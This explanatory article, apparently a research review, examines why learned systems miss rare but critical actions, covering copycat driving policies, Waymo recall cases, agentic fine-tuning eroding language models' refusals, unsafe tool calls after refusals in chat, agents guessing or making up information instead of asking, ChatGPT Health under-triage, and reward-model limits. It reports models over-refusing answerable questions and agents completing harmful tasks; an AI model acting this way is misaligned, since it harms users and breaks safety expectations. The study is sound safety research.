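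With the speed withheld, this design completed 52 of 100 drives in dense traffic. Policies trained with Wen and colleagues' weights completed 42, and plain behaviour cloning with recent images completed 34. The new design also outperformed both in unfamiliar weather and in a town absent from the training data. In many of the plain policy's failures, the car stopped for an obstacle and never set off again. In another example, it drove through an intersection and failed to stop behind another vehicle, so the fault can cause missed stops as well as excessive ones.

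They then tested whether a policy was copying its own past. They took frames in which the car was moving and the policy kept going, and replaced all the past images with copies of the current one, as though the car had been standing still. The road ahead was unchanged and gave no reason to stop, but the plain policy switched to stopping in 41% of these frames. This fell to 23% with the weights and 16% with the new design, so neither method removed the problem.

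Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that other methods scored higher on CARLA at the time. They used an older base system to isolate the copycat problem, so their results don't show how common the problem is in the best driving systems.

More recent work suggests that standard tests can hide the problem. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) point out that a car's future path in recorded traffic depends heavily on how it is already moving. They cite an earlier finding that a simple network using the car's own motion could outperform much more complex driving systems on such data. A planner may therefore score well just by extending the car's current path.

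Zhou and colleagues built a test from Waymo's public driving data to separate the two. The planner receives the same one second of past motion with several different destinations. It might have to turn left where the recorded driver went straight, so extending the current path is often wrong. They report that a planner trained with rewards as well as imitation did better than one trained by imitation alone. The test varies where the car should go, but not whether something in the road requires it to stop.

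### How one missed action leads to more

A missed stop also takes the car into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the demonstrator brakes at once. The recording shows the car at full speed when the pedestrian is far away and nearly stopped when the pedestrian is close. It never shows the car at full speed with the pedestrian close. A policy that misses the first moment to brake is in that situation a second later, with no example of what to do. A copycat policy, which has learned to repeat its recent actions, is even less likely to brake because it has not been braking.

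Ross and Bagnell analysed this kind of compounding error in 2010. Suppose a policy has a chance $\epsilon$ of making a mistake at each step while it is in familiar situations, and that after its first mistake it never recovers and gets every later step wrong. The expected number of wrong steps in a drive of $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[1 - (1-\epsilon)^t\right] \le \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

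With an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps (100 seconds at ten steps a second), the sum is about 368 wrong steps. If the policy could recover from every mistake immediately, the expected number would be 1. For small error rates, doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the number of wrong steps. This growth with $T^2$ is the core of Ross and Bagnell's result.

A car that drifts slightly in its lane can usually steer back, so its errors add up only in proportion to the length of the drive. A missed emergency stop is closer to the worst case, where errors grow faster than that, because the car may have only a second or two to correct the mistake.

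Wen and colleagues could measure the effect because the demonstrator in CARLA was a program, so they could compute what it would have done in the situations their policies reached. When the ordinary policy was given recent images and the speed, its squared error in those situations was 0.11, about eight times its error on held-out demonstrations. Without the speed, it was 0.40, about 19 times the held-out error. Weighting the changepoints cut these errors to 0.07 and 0.16. The makers of the training data had already tried to limit compounding error by disturbing 10% of the demonstrator's actions, so that the recordings would include recoveries. Asking an expert to label the situations a policy actually reaches is a stronger precaution of the same kind.

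### Waymo's missed stops

Waymo's robotaxis have missed rare but mandatory stops, including stops for school buses. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the school-bus fault appeared with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which the company deployed broadly in mid-September. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still extended.

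Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and the company began sending out a correction on 5 November, before its next regular release. The corrected software no longer prioritises clearing the way for other vehicles over staying still for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it planned a recall, and Waymo filed one on 10 December.

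Most of the incidents that NHTSA had identified happened after the correction, and on 6 November 2026 the agency opened query RQ26006 into the remedy. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street.

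Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This doesn't contradict the regulator, because the later incidents may have happened between November and March, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. None of these counts gives a failure rate, which would also require the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered.

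Waymo filed another recall on 19 November 2026, over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a robotaxi obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November, and said the recall was meant to improve how its cars handle such intersections. It also maintains that its cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be the entire fleet, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

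In a third kind of missed stop, the car detects the hazard but doesn't respond properly. A May 2026 recall concerned Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop when they detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

No public evidence links any of these failures to imbalanced training data. Waymo blamed the original school-bus fault on the feature that clears the way for other vehicles, and a remote assistant gave a wrong answer before the Austin incident in January 2026. The regulator is still investigating what caused the cases that came after the update.

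The school-bus failures don't look much like the copycat problem either. A copycat policy that has stopped tends to stay stopped, whereas many of these cars stopped or slowed correctly and then set off too soon. However, the hand-signal collision shows why a driving policy needs memory. Once something hides the officer, the instruction to wait appears only in earlier images.

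## Why do language models fail to refuse, escalate or ask for help?

Language models increasingly work as agents, acting through tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Developers often train them for this by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of completed tasks. These demonstrations contain no harmful requests, so they contain no refusals either. The model has usually learned to refuse in earlier safety training, and fine-tuning on harmless tasks can undo part of that training.

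### What training on completed tasks does to refusal

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small open models on demonstrations of web browsing. They tested each model on 165 ordinary web tasks and 63 harmful ones, both before and after fine-tuning. The table shows the results.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
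|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

Llama refused 20 of the 63 harmful tasks before fine-tuning and only 5 afterwards. The other two models rarely refused before fine-tuning, and their refusals rose slightly, from 2 to 3 for GLM and from 2 to 8 for Qwen. Yet GLM completed twice as many harmful tasks as before, and Qwen four times as many. Most of that increase must come from greater skill. Qwen neither refused nor completed 52 of the harmful tasks before fine-tuning, presumably because it tried and failed, but only 19 afterwards. Greater skill also explains part of Llama's increase, since it completed 24 more harmful tasks but refused only 15 fewer.

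Fine-tuning models to write code reduced refusals more consistently. Refusals of harmful coding tasks fell in all five models tested, which were the same three as before and two commercial ones. Llama's refusal rate fell from 15% to 3% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 20% to 3%, but GPT-4o mini's fell only from 40% to 37%. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. In a second comparison in the same paper, the fine-tuned Llama web agent refused none of the harmful tasks and completed 76% of them.

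The change shows up in the first words of a response. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. All of the original Llama's refusals on the web test began with "I cannot", so whether it refused depended heavily on how likely it was to start with those words. After fine-tuning, the model was much more likely to open by starting the task, even if the task was harmful. The training loss did not counteract this, because the data contained no refusals.

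The fine-tuned model could apparently still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Hahm and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect harmful requests from the model's internal activity, and it gave high scores to explicitly harmful words even in requests that the agent carried out. When the team forced the agent's responses to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task but completed fewer than half as many ordinary ones as before. An automated search found better openings, which raised refusals by an average of 68 percentage points on the web tests and 45 on the coding tests, while success on ordinary tasks fell by about two points. For the Llama web agent, an optimised text at the start of the response brought refusals to 79%, but one at the end of the user's request brought them only to 14%.

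This is a failure of learning in the sense used earlier, because the model's predicted probability of a refusal is too low. But the developer may only need to restore the connection between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, without teaching the model again what one looks like.

The experiment compares models before and after fine-tuning and does not vary the share of refusals in the data. It therefore shows that training without any refusals can make a model refuse less, but not how many refusals would have prevented this.

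### Whether refusals carry over to tool calls

Safety training mostly teaches models to refuse in words, but an agent can also cause harm through a tool call, a structured command that other software carries out. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that refuses a request in conversation also refuses to act on it. They gave five open models 384 harmful requests as ordinary chat, then matching requests with tools available, such as tools for transferring money or changing a student's grade.

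The models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. In the matching test, each model made an unsafe tool call for between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused. This rate did not fall consistently with model size. It was 10% for a model with 7 billion parameters, 52% for one with 14 billion and 23% for one with 70 billion.

A low rate doesn't always mean that a model chooses its actions safely. Command R 7B, the model with the 10% rate, called a tool on 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for the largest model. Its rate was low partly because it seldom used tools at all.

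Adding safety reminders to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, lowered the rate for all five models but did not bring it to zero for any of them. Gupta and colleagues also found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when they had tools. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from making any call.

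The chat version of each request didn't mention tools, while its matching version asked for specific ones, so the wording may explain some of the gap. But Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found a similar gap between words and actions within single responses. They gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages and harmful requests that each included the address of a relevant page. In about a third of the cases where a model fetched the page, it also refused in writing.

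Nawal and colleagues then trained models to refuse such requests in plain text, without training them on tool calls. In three of the model and training recipe combinations they tried, the model made fewer harmful calls and still used the tool for harmless requests. Some harmful calls remained, and the team trained each combination only once. Refusals in text can therefore carry over to tool calls, but only partly and not in every model.

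Withholding a tool call does not always prevent harm either. One of the seven models, Mistral-7B, fetched the page for only 8% of the harmful requests. In 65% of the cases where it did not fetch the page, it gave a harmful answer from memory.

These results suggest that refusing in conversation and refusing when a tool is available are partly separate behaviours, so a single count of refusals in a dataset can mislead a developer about how rare they are. A model may have seen thousands of refusals in conversation but none in a setting where it could have called a tool.

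### Asking for missing information

An agent should refuse a harmful request, but when a harmless request leaves out something essential, it should ask. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents do this. They work at Scale AI, which produces training data and tests for AI models. They put three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". In other tasks, the instructions are ambiguous or contradict each other.

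The agent can send questions to a simulated human. A separate language model compares each question with a list of the gaps and returns the missing information if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Many gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

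With complete information, four leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask for missing information, they solved 4% to 24%. The team chose the tasks to produce a large drop if agents didn't ask, keeping a task only if models almost always failed it without asking and at least one model usually solved it with full information.

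The pass rate also makes the agents' judgement look worse than it was, because a solution is correct only if the agent has closed every gap. If a task has four gaps and an agent has a 61% chance of asking about each, independently of the others, it will close all four in only 14% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39% of the database tasks within three attempts, close to the 36% this calculation gives for three independent attempts.

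Trinh and colleagues therefore score the questions separately. Let $R$ be the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and $P$ the share of its questions that targeted a gap. Their score, called ASK-F1, is

$$\text{ASK-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The score is high only if both shares are high. An agent that asks 50 questions to close four of five gaps has $R = 80\%$ but $P = 8\%$, so it scores 14.5%. On the database tasks, scores ranged from 22% for GPT-5.3-Codex, which asked about only 14% of the gaps, to 57.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

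The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely asked questions and usually went ahead on a wrong assumption. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad to help. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes had the evidence it needed but didn't use it. In 20 of its database failures, it pursued the wrong goal or made up information. In 8 of those 20, it could have asked a question but submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. A model like this needs more help acting on the gaps it detects than detecting them.

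The team also trained Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for what it does. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a new gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it earned up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had asked about. In a task with four gaps, a useful question is therefore worth 0.55 points, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of targeting a new gap is above about 15%, even if the question will probably be irrelevant.

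After training on 120 tasks of one type, the model asked about more of the gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. It also improved on 30 new tasks of the same type and, by a smaller amount, on tasks of the other type. A model can evidently learn from rewards to ask for help. But every task in the test has at least three gaps, so the result doesn't show whether the model would also ask when nothing is missing, which would be tiresome in ordinary use.

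Newer models do far better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the test's public leaderboard, the best model in early December 2026 solved 80% of the tasks when it could ask for help. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved 77% and OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra 65%. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the paper's, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper. Even from 38%, Anthropic's models have doubled their score within a year, and the best models now do about as well as the earlier ones did with complete information. Some developers may have trained on similar tasks, because 200 of the 300 are public.

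### Sending patients to emergency care

In medicine, escalation often means telling someone to go to an emergency department. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested how well it judges urgency, which doctors call triage. They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as test results. They presented each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. This gave 960 responses. The service had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately.

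Among cases with only one correct answer, ChatGPT Health did best on those of intermediate urgency. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patients needed, advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In 65% of the non-urgent cases, it recommended more care than the patients needed, mostly a routine appointment when they could have stayed at home. It sent none of these patients to the emergency department.

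The 52% is 33 errors in 64 responses, so it is less solid than the study's total of 960 responses suggests. All 64 responses were to four vignettes about two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health noted a warning sign in the patient's blood gases but played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. All 128 responses to four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, were correct.

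Another safeguard, ChatGPT Health's crisis-line banner for people who describe suicidal thoughts, depended on details that should not have mattered. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette contained no test results, and in none of the 16 when it included normal results. It appeared for only four of 14 such vignettes.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the test's format accounts for much of the headline figure. The original prompt required the service to answer with one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. The researchers gave the same vignettes to six general-purpose models, but not to ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. With the original prompt, the six models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes in 17% of responses.

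This rate rose to 50% when the team rewrote the vignettes as a patient might and let the models reply in prose. It was 21% when the models answered the rewritten vignettes with a letter. All of the errors in the prose replies were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which the scorers had to count as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the scale had nothing closer. The format had the opposite effect in the team's earlier experiment with their own asthma case. GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. A rate from a single format is therefore a weak guide to how often a model would fail in use.

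Tests of other conditions found fewer missed emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that the chatbots recommended less than emergency care in 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies, or 5.5%. Of all the chatbots' mistakes, 97% were recommendations for overly urgent care. They correctly judged only 20% of the cases that needed attention within a week. When they missed an emergency, they often recognised that the patient was deteriorating badly but recommended less urgent care because some standard sign, such as current violence, was absent. ChatGPT Health reasoned similarly about the asthma patient.

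The rate of under-triage also differs between models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a blinded comparison on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11.

All these tests used written cases with the relevant facts already selected. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own, but did much worse when people supplied the information. Some people left out details or misread the answer, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single term or responded differently to similar symptoms.

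### How far rarity explains these failures

The idea that scarce training data caused ChatGPT Health's errors came from a reviewer, according to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026). The reviewer thought very urgent and very minor cases were probably scarce in the data. Ramaswamy and colleagues added this to their paper as a possible explanation, but did not examine the training data.

Rarity alone doesn't explain these results well. ChatGPT Health was always right about textbook cases of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, which is much rarer than a bad asthma attack. Medical texts presumably call it an emergency almost every time they mention it, so it may not be rare in the training data even though few patients have it. The data may instead lack emergencies that still look mild. The psychiatric results are also hard to explain by rarity alone, because a model that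 favoured common, less urgent answers would miss many emergencies, and these chatbots mostly erred towards too much urgency.

Models may also fail to refuse, escalate or ask for help because they judge their own uncertainty poorly. If a model were less confident when it was wrong, a developer could have it escalate whenever its confidence was low. But ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the team accounted for differences between vignettes. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots stated high confidence in their answers for all 23 emergencies they missed. A threshold on stated confidence would not have caught these errors. The probability a model assigns to each possible answer might be more useful than the confidence it states.

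The evidence that training data matter is strongest for refusals, because researchers have changed the data and measured the result. Hahm and colleagues trained models on data without refusals, and refusals fell in most of their comparisons. Nawal and colleagues added refusals to the training data, and harmful tool calls became less common in some models. Neither experiment separates the effect of having few refusals from the effect of refusals being a small share of the data. That would require keeping the number of refusals fixed and varying only the number of harmless tasks, as Fang and colleagues did with common and rare classes of images.

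## What do preference comparisons miss about rare, serious harms?

A preference comparison records which response a judge preferred, but not how much the choice mattered. A dangerous piece of medical advice and a clumsy phrase each count as one lost comparison when a developer trains a language model on these records. Comparisons can still teach a model to be careful, but only if judges notice the danger and the reward model can recognise the situations in which it arises.

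### How a reward model is fitted

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives for language models. Let $r(x, y)$ be the score that the reward model gives to response $y$ to request $x$. The formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers response $y_c$ to response $y_r$:

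$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 4.6 gives 99%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of $-\ln \sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$ over all comparisons, where $y_c$ is the response the judge chose and $y_r$ the one rejected. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses with high scores.

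This loss has no term for the harm a response could do. For each comparison, the gradient of the loss with respect to the lead has size $1 - \sigma(\text{lead})$, which is close to 0 if the reward model already predicts the judge's choice and close to 1 if it gets the choice badly wrong. It never exceeds 1, however serious the potential harm.

A large lead therefore shows that judges agree, possibly about something trivial. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous health advice. Judges would choose the corrected version nearly every time in both cases, so the formula gives both corrections the same value.

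They also prove that no training method can always find the best model from comparisons alone. Suppose model A gives safer medical advice than model B, and B writes better letters. A developer who cares most about medical safety would prefer A, while one who cares most about letters would prefer B. Both would record the same results, with A winning on the medical request and B on the letter. Any method that sees only those results must pick the same model for both developers, so it is wrong for one of them.

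The proof matters only if a model has to give up quality on one request to gain it on another, because a model that could give the best response to both would satisfy both developers. Some trade-offs do occur in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a training run, the average loss fell but the loss on 27% of the examples rose.

### A worked example: 990 comparisons against 10

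Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 comparisons between a direct answer and a response that first asks a question. In 990 of them, the request is harmless and the judge prefers the direct answer. In the other 10, someone asks what dose of a medicine to take and hints at a kidney disease that makes the usual dose dangerous, and the judge prefers the response that asks first.

If the reward model misses the hint, it can learn only one lead $\Delta$ for direct answers over questions. The total loss is

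$$990 \ln(1 + e^{-\Delta}) + 10 \ln(1 + e^{\Delta}),$$

which is lowest at $\Delta = \ln(990/10) \approx 4.6$. The reward model then favours the direct answer everywhere, including in the 10 dangerous cases. Each dangerous comparison pulls 99 times as hard as an ordinary one at this point, but there are 99 times as many ordinary ones. The result would be the same whether the wrong dose caused a headache or a death.

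If the reward model does recognise the hint, it can learn a separate lead for each kind of request. The 10 dangerous comparisons are then enough to make the question score higher in dangerous cases, because the 990 ordinary ones no longer affect them. But the model may learn this late. Learning to prefer direct answers everywhere lowers the average loss from 0.693 nats before training to 0.056, which is 92% of the possible improvement, even though this rule is wrong in the dangerous cases. Lambert notes that developers usually train reward models for only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting, which leaves little time to learn the dangerous cases.

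Even when ordinary and dangerous cases have separate score gaps, those gaps may not reflect the stakes. Suppose judges choose the direct answer in 980 of the 990 ordinary cases and the question in 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. The direct answer then scores 4.6 points higher than the question in ordinary cases and only 2.2 points lower in dangerous ones. A language model that can tell the cases apart still scores higher by asking when there is danger, but one that can't will answer directly every time.

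*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same mechanism for features such as detail and politeness. If most winning responses share such a feature, a reward model may score it highly even where it is irrelevant. Judges' habits can cause a similar error. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows mathematically that if judges attend to only part of a response and otherwise follow a default, such as favouring concise answers, the fitted scores also reflect the default. The scores then rank a pair in the wrong order when the default outweighs the difference the judges noticed.

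### Do judges undervalue questions?

The example assumes that judges prefer a question when it is needed. Earlier research gave reasons to doubt this. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite the more expert speaker's turns in conversations between people. Clarifying questions made up 3.1% of turns by human emotional supporters and none of the model's. In teaching conversations, they made up 3.8% of the human teachers' turns and 0.6% of the model's. The paper also reports that in UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset, 13.8% of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. That count includes every kind of question, so it doesn't show that responses were rejected for asking useful ones.

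In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that the problem was judging too early, because a judge who sees only the next reply compares an unfinished exchange with a complete answer. They had simulated users answer each clarifying question, then judged the final answer, with ties going to the direct response. They scored three small models on how well their final answers matched what different users had wanted. Models trained on these outcomes scored 33 to 37 out of 100, compared with 28 to 31 for models trained with an ordinary reward model. All of these models asked a question every time. Versions that could choose whether to ask scored 24 to 29, slightly above the 21 to 25 for models that always answered directly.

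Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, found that OpenAI's models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns in real chats, while users clarified in 6% of theirs. But people playing the assistant in another dataset also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns, so these figures don't show that the models asked less than a human assistant would. The difference was larger in how often they volunteered extra material. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, and the human assistants did so in 5%.

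People asking about their own problems may value clarifying questions more than an outside judge does. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two versions of a Google model. One version asked specific clarifying questions in 88% of its first replies, and the other in 8%. Participants rated the first as more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference for which to use next time. The two versions also had different screen layouts, which may explain part of the result.

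However, user satisfaction is a risky substitute for safety. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) describes an experiment with 180 people in which an assistant's recommendations contained planted errors, such as a two-week delivery time when the user needed the product within one. Participants who first answered clarifying questions were more satisfied, but they also accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39% among those who were asked no questions. Training on user satisfaction could therefore reward questions that make people less careful.

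Recent training methods rely more on whether the task succeeded. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) rewards a model for its questions only if its final answer is correct. *Asking What Matters* (2026) rewards questions about information that affects success and that users can realistically provide. Its 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5 on software tasks while asking 41% fewer questions. Success alone is not enough, because a model can succeed by asking far too many questions. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that scores whole conversations, K2-Think V2 had a relatively high success rate but a strongly negative score because it took many turns. Judging by outcome lets a response with a useful question win its comparison, but the dose example would still have only 10 such wins against 990.

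### Unstable judgements about harm

Judges may also be inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

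These errors don't simply cancel out. People who were less consistent than the median rated content as less harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. But the filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the way consistency is measured may explain part of its link with strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

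Unstable judgements do the most damage when there are few examples. In the dose example, if 3 of the 10 dangerous comparisons are judged wrongly instead of 1, the question's lead shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.8.

### Recording how much a preference matters

One remedy is to ask judges how strongly they prefer a response. According to Lambert, developers who collect such grades usually keep only which response won. Meta kept the grades for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin $m$ inside the loss function, which became $-\ln \sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m)$. If judges gave the two responses 5 and 2 points, for example, the margin could be 3. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because it helped less as the amount of data grew.

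A margin would hardly help with the 10 dangerous comparisons if the reward model can't recognise them. It increases each comparison's gradient with respect to the reward difference, but that gradient can't exceed 1 in size. Even an infinite margin on all 10 would lower the direct answer's lead only from 4.60 to 4.58.

Whitfill and Slocum use a loss without this ceiling. They asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and trained the difference in scores to match the stated amount $w$ by squared error. A reward model that can't tell two situations apart then learns the average amount. If judges would pay 1 for the direct answer in each ordinary case and 1,000 to avoid it in each dangerous one, the lead is

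$$\Delta = \frac{990 \times 1 - 10 \times 1000}{1000} = -9.01,$$

and the reward model favours asking everywhere. The lack of a ceiling also makes errors costly. A single mistaken label of 1,000 would cancel 999 correct labels of 1.

The team collected such amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, and the labelling took roughly 6–10% longer than simple comparisons. In a test with pairs of models that differed on only three requests, training on the amounts selected the model people preferred in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for training on wins and losses. A language model trained on the amounts picked the preferred response about as often (51.6%) as one trained on ordinary comparisons (51.1%). When the team weighted each response by its stated value, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. This gain was partly a trade-off against style, on which the model trained on amounts did worse.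 None of these tests measured rare, serious harms, and the judges never paid real money.

Graded labels can also make a reward model more accurate in general. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), graded labels reduced a reward model's errors on a standard test from 433 to 282. The paper also reports less severe errors, but it defines severity by the gap between the model's scores for two responses it ranked wrongly, not by the harm those responses could do.

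Comparisons can measure harm more directly if judges compare the consequences of errors instead of the responses. *UtilityBench* (2026) fits the Bradley-Terry formula to such judgements and converts the score $\eta_i$ of error $i$ into an estimate of harm proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$. An error that scores 4.6 points higher than another therefore counts as 100 times as harmful. The benchmark uses these estimates to evaluate models, but a developer could also use them to weight training examples. This would require at least one example of each serious error, and the estimates would still depend on how consistently judges rank the errors.

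### Separate costs and explicit rules

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, suggests giving helpfulness and safety separate scores, because a single score forces the reward model to trade one against the other. Dai and colleagues developed this idea in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Their judges answered separately which response was more helpful and which was less harmful, and also marked each response as safe or unsafe. The team fitted a reward model $R$ to the first set of answers and a cost model $C$ to the rest, with positive costs for unsafe responses. The policy then had to maximise average reward while keeping average cost at or below a limit:

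$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le 0.$$

In practice, training maximises $R - \lambda C$ and raises the weight $\lambda$ while the average cost $C$ is too high. Safety can therefore have a large weight even if few comparisons concern it. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses to the team's test prompts fell from 53% to about 2.5%. However, harm was common in those tests, and the team had collected plenty of data about it.

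A policy can meet the limit on average cost and still cause a rare disaster. If 1% of responses have a cost of 50 and the rest a cost of −1, the average is −0.49 and the policy passes. Chittepu and colleagues (2025) made the method stricter by accepting a policy only if held-out data show with high confidence that it meets the limit, but the limit still applies to the average. Both methods also need safety-labelled examples of the rare harm and a cost model that recognises that harm in new requests.

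Explicit rules need fewer examples. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model check whether short statements about a response were true, such as that a refusal was judgemental, and added the weighted results to the ordinary reward. On a combined measure of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, the method scored 97.1, against 91.7 for training on human feedback. In the dose example, a rule that deducts 10 points for giving a dose despite a hint of kidney disease would put the direct answer 5.4 points behind instead of 4.6 ahead. But someone must think of the rule in advance, the checker must detect the hint, and some training requests must trigger the rule.

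A rule that rewards caution also needs to penalise needless refusals. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewarded a model for declining unanswerable questions. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model's accuracy on them dropped sharply and it refused more of them.

### Protecting the worst-off group or the worst outcomes

A developer can train the reward model to minimise the loss on whichever group of examples currently has the highest loss, rather than the average loss. In the dose example, the groups would be the ordinary and the dangerous requests. If the reward model can't distinguish them, it minimises the higher loss by scoring answering and asking equally, which gives both groups the same loss. This lead of zero is safer than a lead of 4.6 for answering, but it doesn't favour caution.

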